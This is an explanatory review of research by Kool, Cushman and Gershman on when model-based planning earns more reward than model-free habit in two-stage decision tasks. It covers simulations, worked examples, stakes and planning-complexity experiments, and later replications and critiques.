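# Kool, Cushman and Gershman on when model-based control pays off

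## What are habit and planning in this research, and how are they told apart?

People can often make the same decision by habit, repeating what has worked before, or by planning, thinking through where each option leads. In a series of papers published from 2016 to 2018, Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman, psychologists then at Harvard University, asked when planning brings more reward than habit, and whether people plan only when the extra reward is worth the effort. They used tools from reinforcement learning, the study of how a person, animal or machine learns from reward which actions to take.

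Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), illustrate habit and planning with the trip home from work. Someone who has taken the same route hundreds of times can take it again with hardly a thought. The formal stand-in for this habit is model-free control, which chooses actions by stored values learned from past reward, with no representation of what leads to what. If the traveller has promised to stop at a shop that is not on the usual route, habit doesn't help, and they have to use a mental map to work out a detour. This is model-based control, which computes action values from an internal model of which actions lead to which states and rewards.

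Stored values take little effort to use because they only need to be looked up. But they change only through experience, so if a road closes, a person relying on them will keep choosing it until enough bad trips have lowered its value. Someone with a map can mark the road as closed and recompute every route at once. Planning this way takes time and mental effort, so it may be too slow for urgent decisions, and its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the map.

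Habit and planning usually lead to the same choice, so it is hard to tell which one produced it. To tell them apart, researchers needed a situation where they lead to different choices.

### The Daw task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a small gambling game, here called the Daw task, to tell habit and planning apart. Each trial starts with a choice between two symbols, X and Y. Choosing X leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen the other 30%. The odds are reversed for Y. The 70% outcome is called a common transition and the 30% outcome a rare one. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the one the player picks pays either some money or nothing.

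The transition odds never change, but each of the four second-stage symbols has its own chance of paying out, which drifts by a small random amount after every trial and stays between 0.25 and 0.75. Players therefore have to keep learning which symbols are most likely to pay. Daw and colleagues told participants that each first-stage symbol led mainly to one screen, but not which one. Participants practised for 50 trials with a different set of symbols, so they had to work out the pairings during the real game.

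The two strategies can be told apart mainly after rare transitions, because after common ones they favor the same choice. Suppose a player chooses Y, lands on the pink screen, which usually follows X, and wins. A model-free chooser has learned that Y was followed by money, so this player tends to repeat Y. A model-based chooser has learned that something on the pink screen pays well, so this player tends to switch to X, which is more likely to lead back there. If the player loses instead, the model-free chooser tends to move away from Y, while the model-based chooser tends to stay with Y because it is more likely to avoid the pink screen.

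Over many trials, this gives each strategy its own pattern of choices. A purely model-free chooser repeats a choice more often after wins than after losses, whatever the transition was. For a purely model-based chooser, this holds after common transitions and reverses after rare ones. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in the choices of 17 adults, who each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. The effect of reward was positive in 14 of them, and the interaction between reward and transition was positive in 10.

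### Turning choices into a number

Comparing each trial only with the one before ignores most of a player's history. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) used the same kind of model as Daw and colleagues. It tracks learning from trial to trial and estimates how much each strategy contributes to the player's choices.

The model-free part stores a value Q for every action and corrects it after each experience:

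new Q = old Q + α × δ

Here δ is the prediction error, the gap between what the player got and what the stored value predicted. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap each update closes. At the second stage, δ is the reward minus the value of the chosen symbol. The first choice earns no reward directly, so its δ is the value of the symbol chosen on the next screen minus the value of the first choice. Another parameter, λ, sets how much of the second-stage δ is also used to update the value of the first choice.

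Suppose the player who chose Y, landed on pink and won had started with stored values of 0.40 for Y and 0.60 for the pink symbol. Suppose also that α and λ are both 0.5, close to the medians that Daw and colleagues estimated. When the player reaches pink, Y's value rises by half the difference, to 0.50. The win counts as 1, so the final prediction error is 0.40. This raises the pink symbol's value to 0.80 and Y's by another 0.10 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40), to 0.60. The transition from Y to pink was rare, but the updates would be the same if it were common.

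The model-based part combines the transition odds with the value of the best symbol on each screen:

QMB(X) = 0.7 × (best on pink) + 0.3 × (best on blue)

QMB(Y) = 0.3 × (best on pink) + 0.7 × (best on blue)

If the winning symbol was already the best pink symbol, its rise from 0.60 to 0.80 adds 0.14 to the planner's value for X and only 0.06 to its value for Y. The same win therefore makes the planner more likely to choose X and the model-free chooser more likely to choose Y. The two strategies share the same values at the second stage because there are no transitions left to plan through.

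The model then mixes the two sets of first-stage values:

Qnet = w × QMB + (1 − w) × QMF

The weighting parameter w runs from 0, purely model-free, to 1, purely model-based. Last comes the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities of choice:

P(X) = exp(β × Qnet(X)) / [exp(β × Qnet(X)) + exp(β × Qnet(Y))]

The inverse temperature β measures how closely choices follow the values. At β = 0 the player picks at random, and as β grows they pick the higher-valued option more often.

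Now take another moment in the game, when the best symbol on pink is worth 0.6 and the best on blue 0.4. The model-based values are 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54 for X and 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46 for Y. Suppose that Y has lately had a run of luck, so that its model-free value is 0.55 against 0.40 for X. With β at 5, again near the estimated median, the outcome depends on w:

| w | Qnet of X | Qnet of Y | Higher value | Chance of choosing X |
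|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Y | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.505 | Y | 46% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | X | 60% |

An even mixture still gives Y the higher value here, because the model-free values are further apart than the model-based ones. X has the higher value only when w is above about 0.65. Even a pure planner picks the worse symbol four times in ten, so a single choice is very weak evidence about w. Researchers therefore estimate w from a whole session, by finding the parameter values that make the player's choices most probable.

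For the 17 people in the scanner, the median w was 0.39, with the middle half between 0.29 and 0.59. Across the group, the mixture of the two strategies fitted far better than either strategy alone, but in individual fits it beat a purely model-free account at the usual level of significance for only 5 of the 17. A high w does not indicate a good player, because planning earns almost no extra reward in the Daw task.

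### Is the model-free strategy really habit?

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig dispute the use of "habit" for model-free learning. In *Habits without Values* they argued that habits need not rest on stored values, and that people and animals come to repeat what they have often done, whether or not it was rewarded. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues extend the argument by grouping model-free learning with planning in a single goal-directed system, because a model-free learner still tracks expected reward. They treat habit as a separate process that strengthens an action each time it occurs. In their simulation, one action is rewarded half the time and the other never is, and the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part adjusts soon after the swap, but the habit part keeps favouring the old action until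 the goal-directed part has chosen the new one often enough.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman base part of their case on evidence from the brain. Disabling particular regions can make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, which suggests that the two depend on separate mechanisms. However, signals of model-free and model-based value mostly overlap. Daw and colleagues found both in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked only to model-free learning.

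Later experiments have strengthened the case for value-free repetition. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, had 70 people steer a character through four moves on a grid to hit a target score. The best account of their choices combined reward seeking with a tendency to repeat earlier sequences regardless of reward, although the experiment did not test habit formation. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) goes further and reports modelling evidence that habits grow through repetition alone. In mice, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) identifies a dopamine signal that reinforces repeated actions regardless of value. However, this signal could support reward-guided learning only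 alongside the familiar reward prediction error.

This is less of a problem for w than it might seem. Someone who just repeats old choices does so after wins and losses alike, so they cannot produce the model-free signature, which is a difference in how often people repeat a choice after a win and after a loss. Daw and colleagues did find a general tendency to stick with the same symbol, but their analysis estimated it separately from the effect of reward. w compares planning with learning from reward without a map. That learning takes less computation than planning, whatever we call it, so it still makes sense to ask when planning is worth the extra effort. A low w is much weaker evidence of habits in the everyday sense. Daw and colleagues saw no drift towards model-free choice over their 201 trials, though they had expected the changing rewards to keep the balance steady. Researchers still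 use the old definitions. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes model-free control as repeating previously rewarded actions without thinking.

### Planning with the wrong map

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raise a more awkward problem for the measurement, which is that a player who plans with a mistaken idea of the game can look partly model-free. They argue this in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2020) and describe how they came to it in a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. They had set out to study habits with a two-stage task, but neither strategy could explain their results. They suspected that people had misunderstood the game, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story. The evidence for model-free learning then disappeared, which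 they had not predicted.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, an earlier conference poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), described two simulated planners that the standard analysis classed as mixtures of habit and planning. One learned quickly after common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (0.2), as a person might who dismissed rare transitions as flukes. It readily repeated a choice after a win that followed a common transition, but had little tendency to switch after a win that followed a rare one. Averaged over both kinds of trial, it repeated choices more often after wins than after losses, which is the model-free signature. The other planner wrongly believed that one of the first symbols was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it.

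The poster also reported results from real players who were given a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions. The median w was 0.76 among 21 people with the carpet story and 0.79 among 24 with the spaceship story, compared with 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 among 206 people who played the Daw task for Kool and colleagues. The odds and payoffs were the same as in the original study, so planning was no more profitable.

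These medians are still below 1, and the groups were small. *Active inference and the two-step task* found the same strong signs of planning when it reanalysed the carpet and spaceship data, but this adds little as a replication because the players were the same. When another team gave the carpet instructions to 59 new people, their choices again looked like a mixture of habit and planning, even after the team excluded everyone who had failed a question about the rules. Misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the model-free behaviour in earlier studies, but it is hard to say how much.

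That makes it risky to read a w of 0.39 as "39% planning". Comparing w between conditions with the same instructions is safer, as long as the conditions do not also change how well people understand the game. The carpet and spaceship stories explained the rare transitions in particular, so a task without rare transitions should cause less of this confusion. Kool and colleagues built such a task in 2016, though for a different reason.

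## When does planning earn more than habit?

Kool and colleagues used simulations to show that planning goes unrewarded in the Daw task. Their simulated players had values of w from 0 to 1 in 11 steps and played 201 trials at a time, over a wide grid of learning rates and inverse temperatures. The simulations were repeated with 1,000 sets of drifting reward chances. Within each set, players with different values of w faced the same reward chances, so a lucky set could not favour one strategy. The slope relating earnings to w was close to zero for every combination of learning rate and inverse temperature.

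Planning also had little or no advantage over habit in two variants of the task. In Dezfouli and Balleine's version, each second-stage option is rewarded with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, which occasionally switches between the two values. Planning earned no more than habit there. In the version by Doll and colleagues, there are two starting screens and each choice always leads to the same destination. Planning earned slightly more for simulated players who learned slowly and chose very consistently, but the values fitted to real participants fell outside that range.

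Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already reported that planning earns no more than habit in the original Daw task. They tuned a planner and a model-free learner separately to maximize each one's earnings, then simulated 100,000 trials of each. The planner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than a player who picked the first symbol at random and learned only at the second stage. A player who chose at random throughout won half the time. Almost all the possible gain in the task therefore comes from the second choice, where the two strategies are identical. Kool and colleagues used their grid to show that the result also holds for badly tuned players, which matters because real people are rarely well tuned.

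### Fast change and little noise

In *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans* (2011), Simon and Daw asked which environments favour planning. In an environment that never changes, a model-free learner finds the best actions almost as quickly as a planner, so planning can have a lasting advantage only if the environment changes.

Suppose an action leads half the time to place A and half the time to place B, and each place has its own drifting reward. A planner keeps separate estimates for A and B and averages them. A model-free learner stores a single value for the action, so the gap between A and B acts as extra noise. To average that noise out, the learner has to update slowly, which makes it late to catch up when rewards change. Simon and Daw worked out the variance of each learner's error, U, when it learns at the best possible rate:

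Planner: U = [σ√(σ² + 4ε²) + σ²] / 2

Model-free learner: U = [σ√(σ² + d² + 4ε²) + σ²] / 2

Here σ is the typical size of a change from one trial to the next, ε is the noise in each reward, and d is the gap between A and B. With σ at 0.2, d at 1 and no noise, the planner's error variance is 0.04 and the model-free learner's is 0.12, three times as large. If ε rises to 0.5, the variances become 0.12 and 0.16, and the planner loses most of its relative advantage. Very fast change also removes the advantage, because both learners then choose little better than chance. Planning therefore helps most when rewards change fairly quickly and each reward reliably indicates an option's value.

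They also tested 50 people, who each made 500 choices under one of 12 combinations of drift and noise. People's choices showed less model-free learning when rewards drifted faster and less planning when rewards were noisier. In each case, use of the other strategy stayed about the same. Both results fit the theory, but only in relative terms, since neither strategy increased significantly.

### Five features that cancel the advantage

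The Daw task is poorly suited to planning by this standard, because its rewards are noisy and drift slowly. Kool and colleagues traced the lack of extra reward from planning to five features of the task's design, which they changed one after another in simulation.

When reward chances range from 0.25 to 0.75, any two differ by only about 1/6 on average. Letting them range from 0 to 1 doubles that difference to 1/3, but this change alone helped planners only slightly, and mainly those who learned slowly and chose consistently.

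The chances of reward drift slowly, with a standard deviation of only 0.025 per trial. A model-free learner has time to keep its stored values roughly right, so a planner gains little by adjusting at once. Faster drift increased the advantage of planning up to a standard deviation of about 0.1 with the original range of chances and 0.2 with the wider one. Beyond that the advantage shrank, presumably because the last reward from an option is a poor predictor of the next.

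Rare transitions reduce the benefit of planning. A planner who correctly aims for the pink screen still lands on the blue one 30% of the time. For a planner, the values of the first-stage options, X and Y, therefore differ by only 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3) times the difference in value between the best symbols on the two screens. When Kool and colleagues switched to two starting states with certain transitions, planning earned more at every setting. The new layout also lets planners apply what they learn in one starting state to the other, which might have explained the gain. But when they put rare transitions back into the same layout, most of the gain disappeared.

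A second choice brings the two screens closer in value, because a screen with two symbols is likely to offer something decent. When chances of reward range from 0 to 1, the best symbols on the two screens differ by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.33 when each screen has only one symbol.

By a rough estimate from these figures, the first choice matters little in the Daw task. The reward probabilities there span half as wide a range, so the best second-stage symbols differ by about 0.135, and rare transitions reduce the difference between the first choices to about 0.05. A player who always picked the better first symbol would win only about five more times in 100 trials than one who always picked the worse.

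When outcomes are win-or-nothing, a player can't tell from a single win whether an option wins 74% of the time or 30%. If the option instead gives 0.74 points on every visit, the player learns its current value exactly from one visit. In simulations of a choice between two options, learners picked the better one more often when rewards were given in points, and their value estimates followed the true values more closely. In the two-step task, switching to points clearly increased the reward gained from planning across the whole grid.

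The researchers had added these changes in a fixed order, so the switch to points might have looked powerful only because it came last. To check, they simulated all 32 combinations of the five changes. Single changes did very little, and one slightly weakened the link between planning and reward. The best task with four changes fell 5.7 standard deviations short of the task with all five. All five together made the link about 230 times as strong as in the original Daw task. That ratio is so large partly because the link in the Daw task was almost zero, so the exact number doesn't mean much.

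It makes sense that the changes work best together. A player who knows accurately how much reward each place gives still gains little if they often land in the wrong place, or if the right place gives about the same reward as the other.

### The revised task

The revised task combines all five changes. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships, chosen at random. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Participants make no choice on the planets, where a single alien gives them points. In the 2016 experiment, the payoffs drifted between −4 and +5, with a standard deviation of 2 per trial. Later versions use a range of 0 to 9.

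Because both pairs of ships lead to the same two planets, a planner can use what they learn from one pair when choosing from the other. A model-free learner stores a value for each ship and has to learn each value separately.

Suppose red has been worth 8 points and purple 5, and the player's stored values for all four ships match. The player takes the red ship from the first pair and gets only 2 points. Suppose also that the player updates fully, with α and λ both at 1. If the first pair comes up again, both strategies favour purple, because the value of that red ship has dropped to 2. If the second pair comes up, they disagree:

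| | Red ship, second pair | Purple ship, second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free value | 8 | 5 |
| Model-based value | 2 | 5 |
| Mixed value | 8 − 6w | 5 |

The player hasn't flown the red ship since red's reward fell, so the ship's model-free value is out of date. The mixed value is higher for purple only if 8 − 6w is less than 5, so w must be above 0.5. A player with a lower w will probably fly to red again and get about 2 points instead of the roughly 5 available from purple.

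In this example, planning earns more than habit only because the pair changed. To test how much this matters, Held and colleagues simulated 500 players in each of two versions of the revised task, which was designed to reward planning. When the pair changed on 80% of trials, the correlation between w and total reward was 0.17. When the pair stayed the same on 80% of trials, the correlation was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

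### Did planning pay for real people?

Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online and gave each 125 trials of either the Daw task or the revised task, both with a spaceship story. After they removed people who often responded too late, 381 remained, 197 in the Daw task and 184 in the revised one.

| | Daw task | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Median w | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Middle half of w | 0.00 to 0.66 | 0.04 to 0.85 |
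| Correlation of w with reward | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial at w = 0 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted reward per trial at w = 1 | about 0.52 | 1.25 |

In the revised task, people who planned more earned more. The paper describes the rise from 0.58 to 1.25 points as a 215% increase, but 1.25 is 215% of 0.58, so the rise is about 116%. Even the corrected percentage means little, because payoffs can be negative and the zero point is arbitrary. Over 125 trials, the difference comes to about 84 points, worth about 42 cents to the players.

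Because some players had luckier payoffs than others, the researchers subtracted what each player would have earned by chance. After this correction, the gain across the range of w was 0.51 points in the revised task and 0.01 in the Daw task, or about 6% and 1% of the gap between each task's lowest and highest possible payoffs. The correlation doesn't prove that planning caused the higher earnings, since attentive people may both plan more and make fewer mistakes. But the simulations make a causal link plausible, because the simulated players being compared differed only in w.

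The higher w in the revised task is harder to interpret because the two tasks differ in several ways at once. People may have noticed that planning earned more and done more of it. But Kool and colleagues also suggested that certain transitions or negative payoffs might prompt planning automatically. In their 2018 chapter, they gave loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, as a possible reason.

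People may also look more model-based in the revised task because they understand it better. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* describes the deterministic transitions as an advantage, because w should then mostly reflect how much people use their knowledge of the transitions and not how well they have learned them. This helps in interpreting w within the revised task, but it makes comparing w between the two tasks less fair.

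The estimates of w are also rough. When Kool and colleagues simulated 200 players with known settings and fitted the model to their choices, the estimated w correlated at 0.68 with the true w. That is good enough for comparing large groups but not for saying much about one person. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* reports better estimates from a model that also uses response times. However, much of the extra information comes from the speed of the second choice, and the revised task has no second choice.

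Researchers also can't check the estimates by looking at how often people repeat a choice. If red has given good rewards for a while, a model-free learner will have learned this from both pairs of ships and will tend to go back to red whichever pair comes up. A player who mixes the strategies does much the same. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that small design changes can distort these patterns in other two-stage tasks too. They warned that fitted models will not separate the strategies equally well in every version, and advised researchers to simulate each new design first.

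In the raw data, people who got a good payoff and then saw the other pair of ships returned to the same planet less often than even a purely model-free player should. This is odd, because the fitted model gave planning nearly half the weight in their choices. Kool and colleagues suspected forgetting, since players had gone longer without seeing those ships. They did not test this, so their conclusions depend heavily on the fitted model being right.

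Even so, a task in which planning earns more than habit can help explain why older adults plan less than younger adults in the Daw task. They might just be sensibly saving effort, since planning earns nothing extra in that task. In *Metacontrol of decision-making strategies in human aging*, Bolenz, Kool and colleagues (2019) gave a version of the revised task to 62 younger and 62 older adults. The older group still planned less, which suggests that saving effort is not the whole explanation.

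### Another way to make planning pay

Akam and colleagues had designed their own task, in which planning earns more reward than habit. They reduced the frequency of rare transitions to 20%, left one option on each second-stage screen, and swapped the two screens' reward probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, every 50 trials. When each strategy was tuned to maximize reward, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

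When Kool and colleagues simulated this task across their own grid of learning rates and choice consistency, planning earned clearly more reward than habit only for players who learned slowly and chose consistently. They took this as a point in favour of the revised task, where planning earns more across a much wider range of players. They conceded, though, that people may adjust how they learn to suit the task, which would make the narrow range less of a problem.

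Akam and colleagues had pointed out another difficulty with the regular swaps. A player could learn that there are only two situations, one where the first screen is good and one where the second is, and attach a fixed response to each. In simulation, such a player earned about as much as the planner and made very similar choices without working out where an action would lead. To block this shortcut, the task in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* also occasionally reverses which first action usually leads to which second-stage state.

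Payoffs in the revised task drift at random, so there is no regular swap to learn. A similar shortcut still seems possible, because believing that red is currently good could come to trigger a fixed choice of ship from each pair. But Akam and colleagues expected such shortcuts to develop only with long practice, and Kool and colleagues' participants had just 125 trials.

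## Do people plan more when it pays and less when it is harder?

Kool and colleagues proposed that people weigh the extra reward from planning against the mental effort it takes. In a simple version of the idea, a person plans when

stakes × (reward from planning − reward from habit) > cost of planning

The stakes are a multiplier on the trial's reward, which players learn before they choose. The effort of planning is expressed in points. The numbers below are illustrative. A gain of 0.5 points per trial is close to what planning earned in the revised task, but the values for effort are arbitrary.

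| Extra reward from planning | Cost of planning | Normal stakes | Fivefold stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Habit (0.5 < 1) | Planning (2.5 > 1) |
| 0 | 1 | Habit (0 < 1) | Habit (0 < 1) |
| 0.5 | 3 | Habit (0.5 < 3) | Habit (2.5 < 3) |

Higher stakes can make planning worth the effort only when planning earns more reward than habit. If planning becomes hard enough, people should fall back on habit even when a lot is at stake.

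The rule assumes that planning takes effort. *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2018) reviews the evidence for this. People plan less while they are doing a second demanding task, and people with more working memory tend to plan more. These findings show that planning uses limited mental resources, but not that people choose to plan less to save effort, because someone with too much on their mind may be unable to plan. Better evidence that people choose to save effort comes from other kinds of task, where they avoid mental effort unless the reward makes up for it.

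### Raising the stakes

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested the prediction about stakes. At the start of each trial, a cue told players whether their reward would count once or five times. Among the 98 people analysed in the revised task, w was higher when the stakes were high. Among the 100 analysed in the Daw task, where planning earns almost nothing extra, the stakes made no reliable difference to w.

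This analysis allowed only w to differ between low and high stakes. If high stakes changed something else, such as how carefully people chose, that could have shown up as a change in w. In the paper's supplement, the researchers therefore refitted the model, letting every parameter vary with the stakes. In the revised task, w still rose (t(97) = 3.15, d = 0.32), from a median of 0.65 to 0.87. It still did not change significantly in the Daw task (t(99) = 0.48), and the difference between the tasks was significant (p = 0.014).

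Choices became less random under high stakes by the same amount in both tasks (d = 0.40). Players of the Daw task therefore responded to the cue, but they did not plan measurably more.

A simpler analysis of how often people returned to the same planet gave a similar result. In the revised task, the sign of planning became stronger at high stakes, but the sign of habit did not become weaker, as it should if people rely more on planning and less on habit. Simulations suggest the analysis was not sensitive enough to reliably detect the change in habit. In 100 simulated experiments, it detected the change in planning 99 times and the change in habit only 9 times.

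The comparison between tasks is harder to interpret than the comparison between stakes, because the tasks differ in several ways and any of these differences might stop players of the Daw task from planning more when the stakes rise. A clearer test would vary only how much planning increases the reward.

### Does the stakes effect replicate?

The effect of stakes in the revised task has replicated well. Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity*, found it again in 839 people online (t(838) = 10.21, d = 0.35). Participants earned bonuses of only $0.48 to $1.11 for 200 trials, so a high-stakes trial was worth less than a cent on average.

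The researchers also measured psychiatric symptoms. People with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts planned less at both low and high stakes, but they increased their planning about as much as anyone else when the stakes rose. So someone with a low w may still be able to plan more. The study could not show whether these people were worse at planning, worse at deciding when to plan, or mistaken about the drawbacks and benefits of planning.

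Estimates of w and of choice consistency (β) were strongly correlated, and the two are hard to separate when fitting the model. High stakes affect both, so part of the measured rise in w could be a rise in consistency. Letting both vary, as in the 2017 supplement, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Bolenz and colleagues used the same stakes in their study of ageing. They found that w rose with the stakes overall, but less among older adults. The age difference remained when they compared 26 younger and 26 older adults who had earned similar amounts, so the older group's lower earnings don't explain it.

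Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022), in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, found the effect in two more samples, of 126 and 205 people, although the first included some people whose results had already been published. People also earned more at high stakes. In the second sample, they collected 0.31 more pieces of treasure per trial than the average on offer, compared with 0.18 more at low stakes. These figures leave out the multiplier, so the difference reflects better choices.

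The researchers expected people who enjoy thinking to respond less to stakes, because they should need less reward to make the effort. They found no such relationship, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.12. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people avoid planning because of a general dislike of mental effort, though a questionnaire may be a poor measure of how tiring someone finds this particular game.

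### Making planning harder

In four online experiments with about 100 people each, Kool and colleagues' 2018 paper varied how far ahead people had to think. On shallow trials, players chose among three spaceships, each flying to a different planet. On deep trials, they first chose between two space stations. Each station led to a choice between two spaceships, which flew to the same planets as on shallow trials. Players could reach any planet on every trial, so both kinds of trial offered the same rewards.

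Suppose the red planet is worth 8 points, the purple planet 5 and the yellow planet 2. One station has ships to purple and yellow, and the other has ships to red and yellow. A planner works out that the best planet is worth 5 from the first station and 8 from the second, and picks the second. A model-free player only compares the two stations' stored values, and those values may be out of date.

The researchers estimated w separately for shallow trials and for each of the two choices on deep trials. The means were:

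| Experiment | Shallow trials | Deep trials, first choice | Deep trials, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2. More time and training, with probe trials | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 3. No extra reward for planning, equal waiting times | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 4. No extra reward for planning, more time, with probe trials | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In every experiment, w was lower at the first choice of a deep trial than on shallow trials, a difference called the planning complexity effect. In the basic version, w returned to its usual level by the second choice, when players had only one step left to plan, so they had not simply stopped trying when they saw a deep trial coming.

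Perhaps participants wanted to plan the first choice but couldn't, because they had only two seconds to choose or had forgotten which station led where. In the second experiment, they had ten seconds per choice. Before it began, they had to reach the right planet 15 times in a row on shallow trials and 15 times in a row on deep ones.

It also included 12 probe trials to check whether players knew the map. On these trials, a diamond worth 200 points appeared on one planet, the other planets were worth nothing, and only one first choice led to the diamond. Players chose correctly on 92% of shallow probes and 88% of deep ones. Among the 54 people who got every probe right, w was still lower on ordinary deep trials than on shallow ones (d = 0.28).

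This shows that they knew the map, but not that ordinary deep trials were easy for them. Unlike probe trials, ordinary trials don't show players which planet to aim for, so players also have to remember and compare what three planets are currently worth. Each person also saw only six deep probes. Ability did play some part, because people whose accuracy fell more on deep probes tended to show a larger planning complexity effect (r = 0.28).

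Two other explanations involve reward. After the first choice on a deep trial, people wait longer for the reward, and they may care less about delayed rewards. Simulations also showed that planning the first choice of a deep trial earned less than planning the second. In the third experiment, Kool and colleagues equalized the waiting times and brought back the slowly drifting, win-or-nothing rewards of the Daw task, so that planning earned nothing extra at either choice. The planning complexity effect remained (d = 0.28). It also remained in the fourth experiment, which combined these rewards with probe trials and the longer deadline. The 36 people who got every probe right in that experiment also planned less on deep trials (d = 0.51).

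The researchers also ran an analysis that estimated group and individual parameters together. It gave at least a 98% probability that w was lower on deep trials in three of the experiments, but only 73% in the one with more time and training. This weaker result matters because that experiment was meant to distinguish unwillingness to plan from inability to plan when planning still increased rewards.

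Bolenz and colleagues made planning harder in another way. In some blocks, one pair of ships swapped destinations every 6 to 14 trials, so players had to keep correcting their maps. They planned less in these blocks, and the drop was smaller among older adults. But planning with an outdated map is also less accurate, so the swaps may have made planning less useful as well as harder.

### Why plan when it earns nothing?

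The second and fourth experiments in the 2018 paper differed mainly in whether planning earned extra reward. When it did not, w was 0.21 lower on shallow trials and 0.18 lower at the first choice of deep trials. The experiments used separate groups of people and different forms of reward, but the drop is in the direction the rule predicts.

The level of w is harder to explain. If planning earns nothing extra and takes any effort, people following the rule should never plan. Yet across all choices, w averaged 0.55 in the third experiment and 0.59 in the fourth. Even under a softer rule, which sets w to 0.5 when the benefits of planning balance the effort, w should have been below 0.5.

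The planning complexity effect was also about the same size whether or not planning earned more reward. Kool and colleagues see this as support for their account, because the effort of planning should depend on its complexity and not on the reward it brings. But people who followed the simple rule would already have stopped planning on shallow trials, so deeper trials could not have reduced their planning any further.

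Transitions in these experiments were certain, which might have prompted planning automatically, as Kool and colleagues suggested in 2016. Their other suggestion, negative payoffs, can't be the reason here because nobody could lose points. People may also expect planning to earn more reward because it often does in everyday life, and 200 trials with win-or-nothing rewards would give them little chance to learn that it doesn't here. Some people may instead find shallow trials so easy that not planning saves them almost no effort. The experiments do not show which of these explanations is right.

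### Learning where planning pays

Cues showed players when the stakes were high, but outside the laboratory people usually have to discover where planning is useful. Held and colleagues used the revised task to test whether 140 students could do this. In the first 125 trials, the pair of ships changed 80% of the time for one group, which makes planning more useful, and stayed the same 80% of the time for the other. The students weren't told how often the pair would change. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time.

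In this second part, mean w was 0.79 in the group used to changes and 0.67 in the group used to repeats (d = 0.4). The researchers used a one-sided test, but the difference would also be significant in a two-sided test, with a p-value of about 0.02.

The result depends on the fitted model. When the researchers directly compared how often players returned to the same planet, they found no clear difference between the groups. That check separates the strategies poorly in the revised task, so it neither supports nor refutes the result. The students also received no money for their points. Those used to changes may just have had more practice at carrying knowledge from one pair to the other, without weighing effort against reward.

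### A null result with tenfold stakes

In *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025) looked for the same trade-off in how people learn from others. A learner can copy what an expert does, or work out what the expert wants and find the best way to get it. They assumed that copying took little effort and inferring the goal took more. In their simulations, inferring the goal also earned more than copying.

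They had 226 people play a fishing game in which only one kind of fish was valuable at any time. The players watched a mentor who always knew which fish that was. At the start of each block, the mentor chose a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish, because the only alternative had no chance. The mentor then chose a boat with an 80% chance when it was available, and went back to the 20% boat when it wasn't. Players then chose between these two boats. Someone who copied the mentor's last choice would take the 20% boat, while someone who had worked out which fish the mentor was after would take the 80% boat.

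In half the blocks, the valuable fish was worth ten times as much. Players inferred the goal on 62% of these test choices overall, and the stakes made no detectable difference (p = 0.84). The researchers had preregistered their main analysis, and a pilot study had suggested that 240 people would give a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

Levy and colleagues think that inferring the goal may have been too easy in this game. If it takes almost no effort, people should do it whatever the stakes. That is plausible, but it makes the cost-benefit account hard to test, because an effect of stakes supports the account, while the lack of one can mean that the task took little effort. Researchers would need to measure effort separately to rule out that explanation. It is also odd that players inferred the goal only 62% of the time if doing so took almost no effort, though Levy and colleagues suggest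 that some players lost attention or did not understand the mentor's choices.

### Can planning take less effort than the alternative?

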